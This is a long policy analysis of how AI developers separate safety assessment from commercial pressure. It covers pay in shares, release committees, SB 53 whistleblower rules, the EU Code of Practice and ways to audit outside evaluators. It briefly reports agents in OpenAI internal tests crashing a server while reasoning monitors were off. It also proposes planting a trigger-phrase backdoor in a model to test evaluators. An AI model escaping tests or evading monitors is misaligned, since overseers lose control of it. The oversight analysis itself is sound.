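Anthropic employees and outside critics have argued in public about how staff should be paid. The critics think that people who assess the company's risks should not stand to lose a lot of money if they find that a model is unsafe. The boldest proposal is that nobody at a frontier developer should hold shares. A narrower one is to pay safety staff the same total as other staff, but in cash. If the company refuses, safety staff could turn down shares, though that would discourage people who care about both safety and money from taking safety jobs.

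Some employees who keep their shares say they want the money partly to give it away, and that the good it could do outweighs the bias. Others doubt that shares affect their judgement much compared with their friends, colleagues and the wish to keep an interesting job. A cash salary would not remove those influences, and an employee could still lose it by annoying the wrong people. One employee suggested that a warning may persuade colleagues more if the person giving it stands to lose money too.

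The critics answered that people are often unaware of what sways them, so shares may bias even an employee who never thinks about them during an argument. This seems right. The point about friends and colleagues may also be right, but that is a reason to deal with both problems rather than to treat the financial one as harmless.

Donations are not a complete solution either. One employee said that Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, up to half their shares. If the researcher with $4 million in shares pledged half, and Anthropic made the match in shares too, charities would eventually receive shares worth $8 million. A 5% fall in the price would cost her $100,000 and the charities $400,000. Someone who cares a lot about those charities might be even more reluctant to recommend a delay.

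The evidence from banks gives some support to the view that safety staff's shares in the company matter less than critics fear. Bias at the twelve sanctioned banks disappeared even though analysts' pay could still depend on the whole firm's results. But a single model release can change the value of an AI company, whereas an analyst's rating rarely had much effect on a large bank's profits.

A reasonable compromise is to give the few people who write or approve release assessments cash instead of shares, and to buy back or exchange the shares they already hold. Other safety researchers could keep theirs. This would use cash the company might prefer to spend on chips, and it would not help much if the executives who receive the assessments still hold far more shares.

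### Delaying a release

Credit rating agencies use a committee vote to stop one person from pushing through a rating, but Sean Egan of Egan-Jones got around this by changing who voted. An AI company could use a similar committee for releases, as long as the executives in charge of the launch cannot choose or replace its members. This committee would face more pressure than one at a rating agency, because an agency that refuses a rating may lose one client, while a developer that delays a release may fall behind its competitors in its whole business.

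A safety committee can't do its job if models can be released before it reviews them. According to NeuronFeed, the former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell thought the model posed little risk but that OpenAI needed to set a good precedent.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that chief executive Sam Altman once wrongly told her that the lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board. Asked if she thought he was telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). A company can make this harder by requiring a signed approval, not just an executive's word, before engineers can put each version of a model on public servers.

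OpenAI now has two levels of review. A Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several departments, evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders (OpenAI, 2025). The board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, sits above it. Altman served on the committee until that September. The Decoder listed the members under Kolter as Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

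In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, agreed not to block OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of a new for-profit company that runs the business. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) protects the committee in several ways:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
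- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

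On paper, these powers are stronger than any that investment bank analysts had. Kolter said at the time that the terms largely confirmed what the committee could already do. He declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever delayed a release.

Kolter said under oath the following May that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, adds that he reported no pushback. OpenAI has not said publicly which models these were, how long they were delayed or why. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that caused them little difficulty.

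The Hugging Face incident showed that a power over releases does not cover internal tests, which is where the agents were running. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The software that monitors models' written reasoning was not running on the tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the attack. The committee's approval right may cover such tests, but OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

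A company could instead list events that staff must report to the committee within a day, such as a model getting out of its test environment or someone switching off a monitor. The committee would then not have to rely on a manager to judge whether a problem was serious enough to report.

OpenAI did slow down afterwards. According to the company, it paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. In August it also paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules, after finding that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. These decisions show that the company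 will sometimes wait, but they are weaker evidence about the committee because it is unclear who made them.

Anthropic gives much of this responsibility to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy for handling catastrophic risks from its models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the job in October 2024. He knows the models well, but he has a founder's stake in the company and helps lead the research that a delay would hold up. A bank would have a similar conflict of interest if it put its head of trading in charge of compliance.

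The policy has also become less strict. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers could end up in the lead. The new version relies more on published risk reports and outside review. An officer who enforces a company's own policy loses power when the company relaxes it, even if the officer's formal duties stay the same.

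Google DeepMind uses councils of senior staff. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, advises on the risks of very capable AI. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, these councils, or a similar one at Google, were to approve the company's plan when a model neared a dangerous level of ability. Because Google executives run them, the councils are more like a bank's internal review committee than an independent board.

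| Body | Formal power | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends; leaders decide | No public count of how often leaders disagreed |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Two formal delays by May 2026, and some informal ones |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves release decisions with the chief executive, under the 2024 policy | Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025; no publicly known veto |
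| Google DeepMind's councils | Review projects and approve plans for dangerous abilities | A predecessor reviewed the release of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes; no publicly known delay |

A body with no objections on record may never have needed to object, may have objected in private, or may not have dared to object. Companies could settle this by publishing a yearly count of the releases each body reviewed, delayed and changed, without naming the models.

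### Publishing the findings

Under US rules, investment bankers may not review an analyst's draft report. A similar rule for an AI company would stop the executives in charge of a launch from editing the safety team's findings. But a bank's analysts write for the public, while a safety team's report may contain trade secrets or explain how to misuse the model. Somebody has to remove those parts. The company could give this job to its security staff and let the safety team tell the board about any cut that changes a conclusion.

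California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from using models internally. Developers still write both summaries themselves, so they may leave out a worried researcher's view.

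OpenAI's agreement with California also requires the company to report publicly, at least once a year, on progress towards its mission. OpenAI had not published the first report by September 2026. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose in that report when the Safety and Security Committee used its powers and what staff the committee has.

Outside evaluators working inside the company could publish what employees cannot. In September 2026 Altman promised them access similar to an employee's, and the three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep that promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces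 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Going over the chief executive's head

The 2003 settlement let an analyst speak, without the bankers present, to the committee that approved deals. A head of safety could have the same right with the board, and could meet its independent directors alone several times a year so that asking for a meeting does not seem rebellious. But directors may know much less about AI than a bank's deal committee knows about deals, and they may depend on the chief executive for their information.

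OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee needs its own staff. Without them, its part-time directors have to check the work of a company with about 200 safety employees mostly by asking it questions. The company has to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give out grants.

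The nonprofit's board also largely consists of the company's directors, who would have to overrule themselves to stop something they had approved as company directors. The 2025 terms therefore required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the same deadline. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

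In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit board and the committee. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) mentions no seat on the company's board, so he probably fills the second place. He put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 15% over three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. The committee now has at least one expert member who is openly worried, but it is too early to know whether he will change its decisions.

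Anthropic has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees choose a growing number of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares that pay them if Anthropic prospers. By April 2026 they had chosen a majority of the board, so they could in principle get a chief executive removed for ignoring serious warnings.

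The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, but there is no public record of it intervening in a release. It is also less secure than it looks, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent, though doing so would bring them bad publicity. For someone on the safety team, the Trust is a slow remedy, since replacing a director takes months and a launch decision may take only days.

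Google DeepMind has no comparable body between its staff and its owner. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give it more independence from Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

### Whistleblower protection under SB 53

If the board does not listen, an employee can go to the government. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

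The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's own managers, and certain colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell the company's officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. Anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report does not get to see it. These deadlines are useful because they prevent a manager from ignoring a report indefinitely.

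SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors, and employees in other roles such as product engineers, would have to rely on other laws. The Act also does not protect reports to evaluation organizations or journalists. So if OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for how he communicated with METR, the Act might not help him, even if he was describing a real danger.

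The protection also depends on what the company has promised. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who reports that the company broke its framework is reporting a breach of the Act. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet this requirement. Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework leaves out several commitments in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, such as stopping development when a model reaches a critical level of ability. An employee who reports a broken promise from the older document may therefore have the much harder task of proving that the breach created a catastrophic danger.

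Courts have had little time to interpret the Act. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer in California who now heads an AI safety think tank sued the company, alleging that it illegally fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). The case may show how well a dismissed employee can prove why they were fired, whichever law applies. A safety researcher should keep dated copies of warnings where company policy allows, since the company controls nearly all the other evidence.

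### Internal duties in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to an official design for a safety team. Developers that sign its safety chapter must divide responsibility for serious ("systemic") risks among four roles, which resemble those in a bank:

| Role | Who could hold it | What the person or body does |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent body | Supervises how executives handle the risks |
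| Ownership | Executives such as the head of research | Manages the risks that their own work creates |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Helps the owners and checks on them |
| Assurance | Internal audit or an outside reviewer | Tells the oversight body whether the system works |

The third row is the most useful, because a company can show that it complies by giving that role to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would be hard to fit into that role because he is also chief science officer. Anthropic could count him as an owner of the risks and give the monitoring to someone else.

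The Code also requires enough staff, money, information and computing power for each role. It does not set a percentage, so a company could repeat OpenAI's experience with the Superalignment team and still argue that the resources were adequate. A regulator could ask for the log of refused computing requests to test that argument.

The Code suggests pay incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and give assessors enough independence to be unbiased, but it does not ban pay in shares. Under the Code, companies should also tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities. None of these measures gives the safety team a veto. The board committee in the first row can still approve a release against the team's advice, and the Code does not require it to disclose publicly that it did so.

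## Testing whether a separation holds

Whoever fills the EU Code's assurance role, or judges any other separation, can't rely on the written policy, since Morningstar and Egan-Jones both had one. They can check records to see who dealt with whom and what changed afterwards, and outcomes to see whether companies with more to offer the assessor get milder judgements. It makes sense to start with records, because they can reveal a problem in a single case, while testing outcomes takes many cases.

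### Checking the records

The inspector should choose the cases and give no notice of the choice. A workable sample is ten recent evaluations picked at random, plus every evaluation in which the developer disputed a finding. The random cases show normal practice, and the disputed ones are where pressure was most likely. For each case the inspector compares four records with something that the evaluator's managers would find hard to alter:

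| Record | Compare it with | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | The list of people assigned to the evaluation | A negotiator opened draft findings, or several people share an account |
| Contacts between testers and negotiators | Calendars, phone and chat records, dates of contract talks | A finding changed the day after an unlogged call |
| Drafts from before and after the developer saw them | The developer's written comments | A conclusion became milder and nobody recorded any new evidence |
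| Evaluations that the evaluator never published | Contracts, computing bills and logs of model use | Most of the missing evaluations had bad results |

The same checks work for a safety team inside an AI company, with the executives in charge of the launch in place of the negotiators.

The inspector should probably spend the most time on the draft reports. Brundage and colleagues think a developer should be able to correct factual errors and add context at set points in an audit, as long as the auditor documents the developer's objections. The inspector can sort the changes that followed those objections into factual corrections, removed secrets, new wording and new conclusions. Suppose 34 of an evaluator's 40 wording changes made the report milder. That alone would prove little, since developers rarely complain that a report is too kind. The inspector should ask what evidence the developer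 gave for each of the 34, and whether developers that don't pay the evaluator get as many concessions for the same number of comments.

Unpublished evaluations are harder to find because the evaluator may not have kept a list. But testing a model requires sending it questions, which leaves a usage log and often a bill. If the logs record 30 evaluations and the evaluator has published 22, the inspector should read the other eight. Some may have failed for ordinary reasons, such as broken software. But if six of the eight found something alarming, compared with five of the 22 published, the evaluator should have to explain why it didn't publish those six.

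### Messages that nobody kept

This kind of check fails if people discuss their decisions somewhere the inspector can't look. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) penalized two credit rating agencies, DBRS and Kroll, for failing to keep text messages about ratings. Since at least July 2019, DBRS employees, some of them senior, had texted each other about ratings and about adjusting the results of the model they used for certain bonds backed by commercial mortgages. When DBRS introduced new work phones in 2022, at least nineteen analytical employees wiped their old ones on the firm's instructions, which its compliance department had approved. At Kroll, senior executives and heads of rating groups also texted about ratings, and the firm kept only a minority of the messages. DBRS paid $6 million and Kroll paid $4 million, and both admitted the findings.

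In a separate order, the SEC found that between July 2019 and November 2022 DBRS had systematically adjusted its ratings of the same type of bond in a way that its published methods did not describe. DBRS paid another $2 million without admitting or denying the findings. The lost messages therefore dealt with a subject of particular interest to an investigator. Nobody can now find out whether they contained ordinary technical arguments or signs of pressure from clients.

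A year later, six more agencies, including Moody's, S&P and Fitch, admitted similar failures and agreed to pay more than $49 million in total (SEC, 2024). The SEC's yearly examinations evidently did not stop the agencies' staff from texting.

An inspector can look for gaps left by missing messages by reading everything in the archive from the day a disputed finding changed. If five people agreed on a new conclusion in one afternoon and the archive has no messages between them, they either talked in person or used another channel. Searching for phrases like "text me" may show which. The developer also has its own copy of any conversation with the evaluator, and the evaluation contract could let the inspector ask for it. A firm could also require somebody outside the team to copy the messages on a work phone before anyone wipes or replaces it, which would have helped at DBRS.

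### Tuch's proposal

Even complete records won't reveal that a tester went easy on a large client if nobody asked them to. Tuch had a similar difficulty detecting leaks inside banks. In early 2007 the telephone company Verizon hired JP Morgan to advise on buying a smaller company, Rural Cellular. While the plan was secret, JP Morgan's traders began buying Rural Cellular's shares, which jumped 34% when Verizon announced the deal. The bank told the Wall Street Journal that its barrier had worked and that it had bought the shares for clients, and a single well-timed purchase is not enough to disprove this.

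Tuch proposed in 2014 that regulators look at all such trades together. For each bank, an expert would calculate the yearly return, after adjusting for the market, on shares of companies about which the bank held clients' secrets. The expert would then compare it with three benchmarks, each of which tests a different innocent explanation. An inspector could use the same reasoning on an evaluator suspected of favouring the developers that pay it:

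| Innocent explanation for the bank's profit | Tuch's benchmark | Equivalent for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Its traders are skilful | Its return on shares of companies whose secrets it did not hold | What it misses in models from developers that don't pay it |
| The companies were unusual | Similar banks' returns on the same shares | What other evaluators miss in the paying developers' models |
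| Its traders happen to understand these companies | Its return on the same shares at times when it held no secrets | What it missed in the same developers' models before they began paying |

Suppose JP Morgan had beaten the market by 5% on the first group of shares and had earned nothing unusual on any benchmark. Tuch would infer that the barrier had failed, unless the bank could explain the result, for example by showing that clients had ordered the trades. A bank that could not explain it would pay a fine and have to publish the results every year, so that clients could take their business elsewhere. A bank with a good barrier could use the same figures as evidence that it had done nothing wrong.

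The inference needs care with small numbers. In Tuch's illustration, the benchmark returns are statistically indistinguishable from zero. But a return of 3% can be indistinguishable from zero simply because the bank made few trades. If both the 5% and the 3% are uncertain by 2 points, the first is statistically significant and the second is not, yet the difference between them is

5 − 3 = 2 points, with an uncertainty of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

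which could easily be chance. The expert should therefore test the difference itself.

Tuch acknowledges that the test cannot show whether a barrier failed in a particular deal, and that it works only where outsiders can tell when a bank had confidential information, as they can with a merger or a loan. Banks might also supply incomplete data, and each side might hire its own statisticians to dispute the result. Tuch replies that US courts already accept statistics as evidence of discrimination by employers, who also rarely admit wrongdoing, and that statistical analysis first exposed companies that secretly backdated their executives' stock options.

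Another weakness is that the bank would hire the expert. Tuch rejected having rating agencies do the calculations partly because whoever paid the agencies might influence them. Under the plan, regulators would approve the experts and other experts would review their work, which should help, but a bank could still look for the most lenient approved expert. The proposal also depends on detailed trading records. The shekel-trade study later showed how much researchers can learn when a central bank collects nearly all such records.

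### Repeating an evaluator's tests

An evaluator makes no trades that an inspector could study, but an outside team can repeat its tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. To look for favouritism, the inspector would:

1. Pick evaluations at random from two groups, developers that pay the evaluator and developers that don't.
2. Give an outside team the same version of each model, the same access and the same amount of time.
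3. Keep the team from learning the original result or which developers pay.
4. Subtract the original score from the team's score, and compare the average gap in the two groups.

The third step is difficult because it is often possible to tell who made a model, and an evaluator's funding may be public. The inspector can at least hide the original result and choose a team with no developers as clients. The team could reuse secret questions in an enclave like the one in Google's double-blind pilot.

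Suppose the evaluator reported that a model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and the outside team gets it to complete 46%. The outside team may have had better ideas, so the 6-point gap is not by itself a sign of bias. But if the gap averages 7 points for paying developers and 4 for the others, the evaluator has missed 3 points more on its clients' models, and that difference in their favour needs explaining.

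Now suppose the inspector repeats 20 evaluations in each group, and the gaps within each group have a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result away from the truth, is

√(6² ÷ 20 + 6² ÷ 20) ≈ 1.9 points

The 3-point difference is about 1.6 standard errors. Researchers usually want about 2, a threshold that chance would reach only 5% of the time if there were no real difference. These 40 evaluations are therefore inconclusive, consistent with anything from a bias of almost 7 points towards payers to a bias of nearly 1 point against them. A study of this size would detect a true difference of 3 points only about one time in three.

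To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the inspector would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6 ÷ 3)² ≈ 63 evaluations in each group

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. That means repeating 126 evaluations. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit of a frontier developer, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, could cost $300,000 to $600,000. If each repeat cost as much, the whole study would cost between $38 million and $76 million. Repeating an automated quiz would be far cheaper, but an evaluator has much less room to be lenient when a computer marks the answers.

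Even 126 evaluations might not be enough, because the formula treats each one as independent, and the 63 for paying developers might come from only three companies. If one company's models are unusually hard to test, the evaluator will miss more in all of them, whoever pays. Comparing the same developer's models before and after it began paying would help a little, but more consistent tests would help more. If the standard deviation fell from 6 points to 3, the inspector would need only 16 evaluations in each group.

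If an evaluator takes no money from developers, the inspector could instead compare developers that give the evaluator access before release with developers whose models it tests only after release.

Most evaluators have too few cases to prove statistically that they are unbiased, and will not have enough for years. A board should therefore give little weight to a small comparison that "found no significant bias", because a biased evaluator would often get the same result. It should rely more on checks that can produce evidence from a single case.

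### Checks that work with few cases

An inspector can plant an error and check whether it reaches the final report. For example, the inspector could train an open-weight model to ignore its safeguards whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, then submit it as a new model from a large client. The testers would know that such models turn up occasionally, but not when. If they miss the fault, they may have lacked skill or time. If the fault appears in their notes but not in the final report, someone removed it, and the drafts should show who. Even one planted error can therefore be useful. A clean record is weaker evidence, because an evaluator that catches all ten planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

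The planted fault should be harmless, and the inspector has to step in before the evaluator publishes a warning about a model that doesn't exist. The inspector could also submit the same faulty model to two teams, presenting it to one as a major client's and to the other as an unknown company's. This would come closest to testing commercial pressure directly, though the teams must not discuss the model with each other.

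A second assessor costs less than a full repeat. Someone who has not seen the draft report reads the same test results and writes down a conclusion before learning what the first assessor decided. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors agree given the same evidence. If two assessors often disagree even about developers that pay nothing, the evaluator's judgements vary too much to detect bias. If they usually agree but the first is more lenient about one large client, the board should ask why. The second assessor should also propose tests that the first team left out, because reading the results alone won't reveal them.

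Preregistration makes an evaluator's effort easier to check. Before testing begins, the evaluator writes down its questions, its measures, how many days it will spend and what result would count as dangerous, and gives a dated copy to someone outside the organization. An evaluator that planned four weeks of attempted cyberattacks but stopped after one then has to explain why. Testers may discover what matters only halfway through, so they need to be able to change the plan. They can do so if they record each change and its reason before they see how it affects the result.

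The contract should also require the evaluator to publish whatever it finds. Some details will have to wait until the developer has fixed a weakness, and some may never be safe to release. But the evaluator can always publish a short notice naming the model and giving the dates, scope and overall conclusion. If the evaluator has registered its plan, readers can tell when a notice is missing.

None of these checks requires a large organization. An evaluator that tests six models a year could register all six plans, get a second assessor for two of the models and be tested with one planted error. Its staff would then know that someone might notice if they softened a report, although the results would not measure the evaluator's bias.

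### Making a breach cost more than it gains

Whether that knowledge changes behaviour depends partly on what happens to an evaluator that gets caught. In a purely hypothetical example, an evaluator can expect to earn an extra $400,000 in future fees by softening one report. The chance of detection is 5%, and the penalty is $2 million. The expected penalty is

0.05 × $2 million = $100,000

so the evaluator comes out $300,000 ahead. To wipe out the gain, the penalty would have to be at least

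$400,000 ÷ 0.05 = $8 million

A small evaluator may not have $8 million. Once a penalty is large enough to bankrupt the organization, raising it further changes nothing, so it is usually more practical to raise the chance of detection. Suppose an inspector repeats a random fifth of the evaluations, and each repeat exposes a softened report half the time. The chance of detection is then 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%, and the expected penalty is $200,000, which is still too little. But if the evaluator would also lose its accreditation, and with it $5 million of future income, the expected loss becomes

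0.10 × ($2 million + $5 million) = $700,000

and softening the report no longer pays.

Tuch used similar reasoning but based the fine on the harm to others rather than the firm's gain. Dividing the harm by the chance of detection gives a fine large enough that, on average, the firm pays for all the harm its breaches cause. Such fines quickly become unrealistic for AI evaluators, because a softened report could contribute to the release of a dangerous model, and the harm could far exceed anything an evaluator could pay. That is a reason to check the most important reports before a release, when the developer can still act on them.

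The penalty for missing records also matters, because an evaluator that would be fined much less for wiping a phone than for softening a report has an incentive to wipe the phone. DBRS paid three times as much over its missing messages as over the undescribed adjustments, which is a sensible ratio if the aim is to preserve evidence.

The calculation assumes that someone decides to soften a report. Penalties have less effect on a tester who has persuaded herself that a client's model is safe, though they may lead her managers to hire a second assessor. Punishment may have helped at the sanctioned banks, but they changed their rules at the same time.

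### Who could inspect the evaluators

Developers may soon hire many more assessors. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a safety accord with the White House. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

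Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter entry rules, but the objection is sound. The accord's board committees could fill part of the gap by asking their auditors for drafts, contact logs and registered plans. But these committees belong to the company being assessed, and some directors may be happy with a lenient auditor.

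Brundage and colleagues propose a separate non-profit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of US public companies. It would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them and inspect their work, and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. Its methods would include having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. A government would give final approval to its standards, but the non-profit could offer higher salaries than a government does, which it would need to hire people who understand the tests. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to keep it from serving the industry.

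The PCAOB's history suggests two precautions. Its staff leaked inspection plans to KPMG, so the new body should choose its cases late and tell very few people which ones. The body also needs protection from politicians. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that the Trump administration gave the PCAOB new leadership in February. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, which would make the body harder for any one government to take over but also harder to set up.

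Another model is FINRA, which brokers fund and the SEC supervises. Lawfare reports that the idea of a similar body for AI spread quickly in 2026: Google published a version in June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for one in July, and the Treasury secretary helped develop a proposal that went to the White House for review. Such a body would mainly supervise developers, but it could also inspect their evaluators. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that industry funding would create much the same conflict as issuer-pays credit ratings. FINRA addresses this by having more public governors than industry ones, though even public governors can acquire conflicts over time. A body funded by developers' fees might also find it easier to discipline an evaluator for mishandling confidential information than for being too lenient with developers.

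If evaluators were licensed, an inspector could revoke their licences. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which favours licensing, contrasts government-licensed evaluators with OpenAI's proposal, under which developers would hire their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for one institution to both accredit and fund evaluators. That could free evaluators from relying on developers' money, but an institution that has spent millions on an evaluator may be slow to declare it unfit. Different people should make the accreditation and funding decisions, and neither group should report to the other.

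Little of this exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal rules depends on assessor institutions, most of which have yet to be built. An evaluator can prepare for inspection now by keeping its drafts, messages, computing bills and abandoned results, because an inspector who arrives in 2028 will not be able to recover records deleted in 2026.
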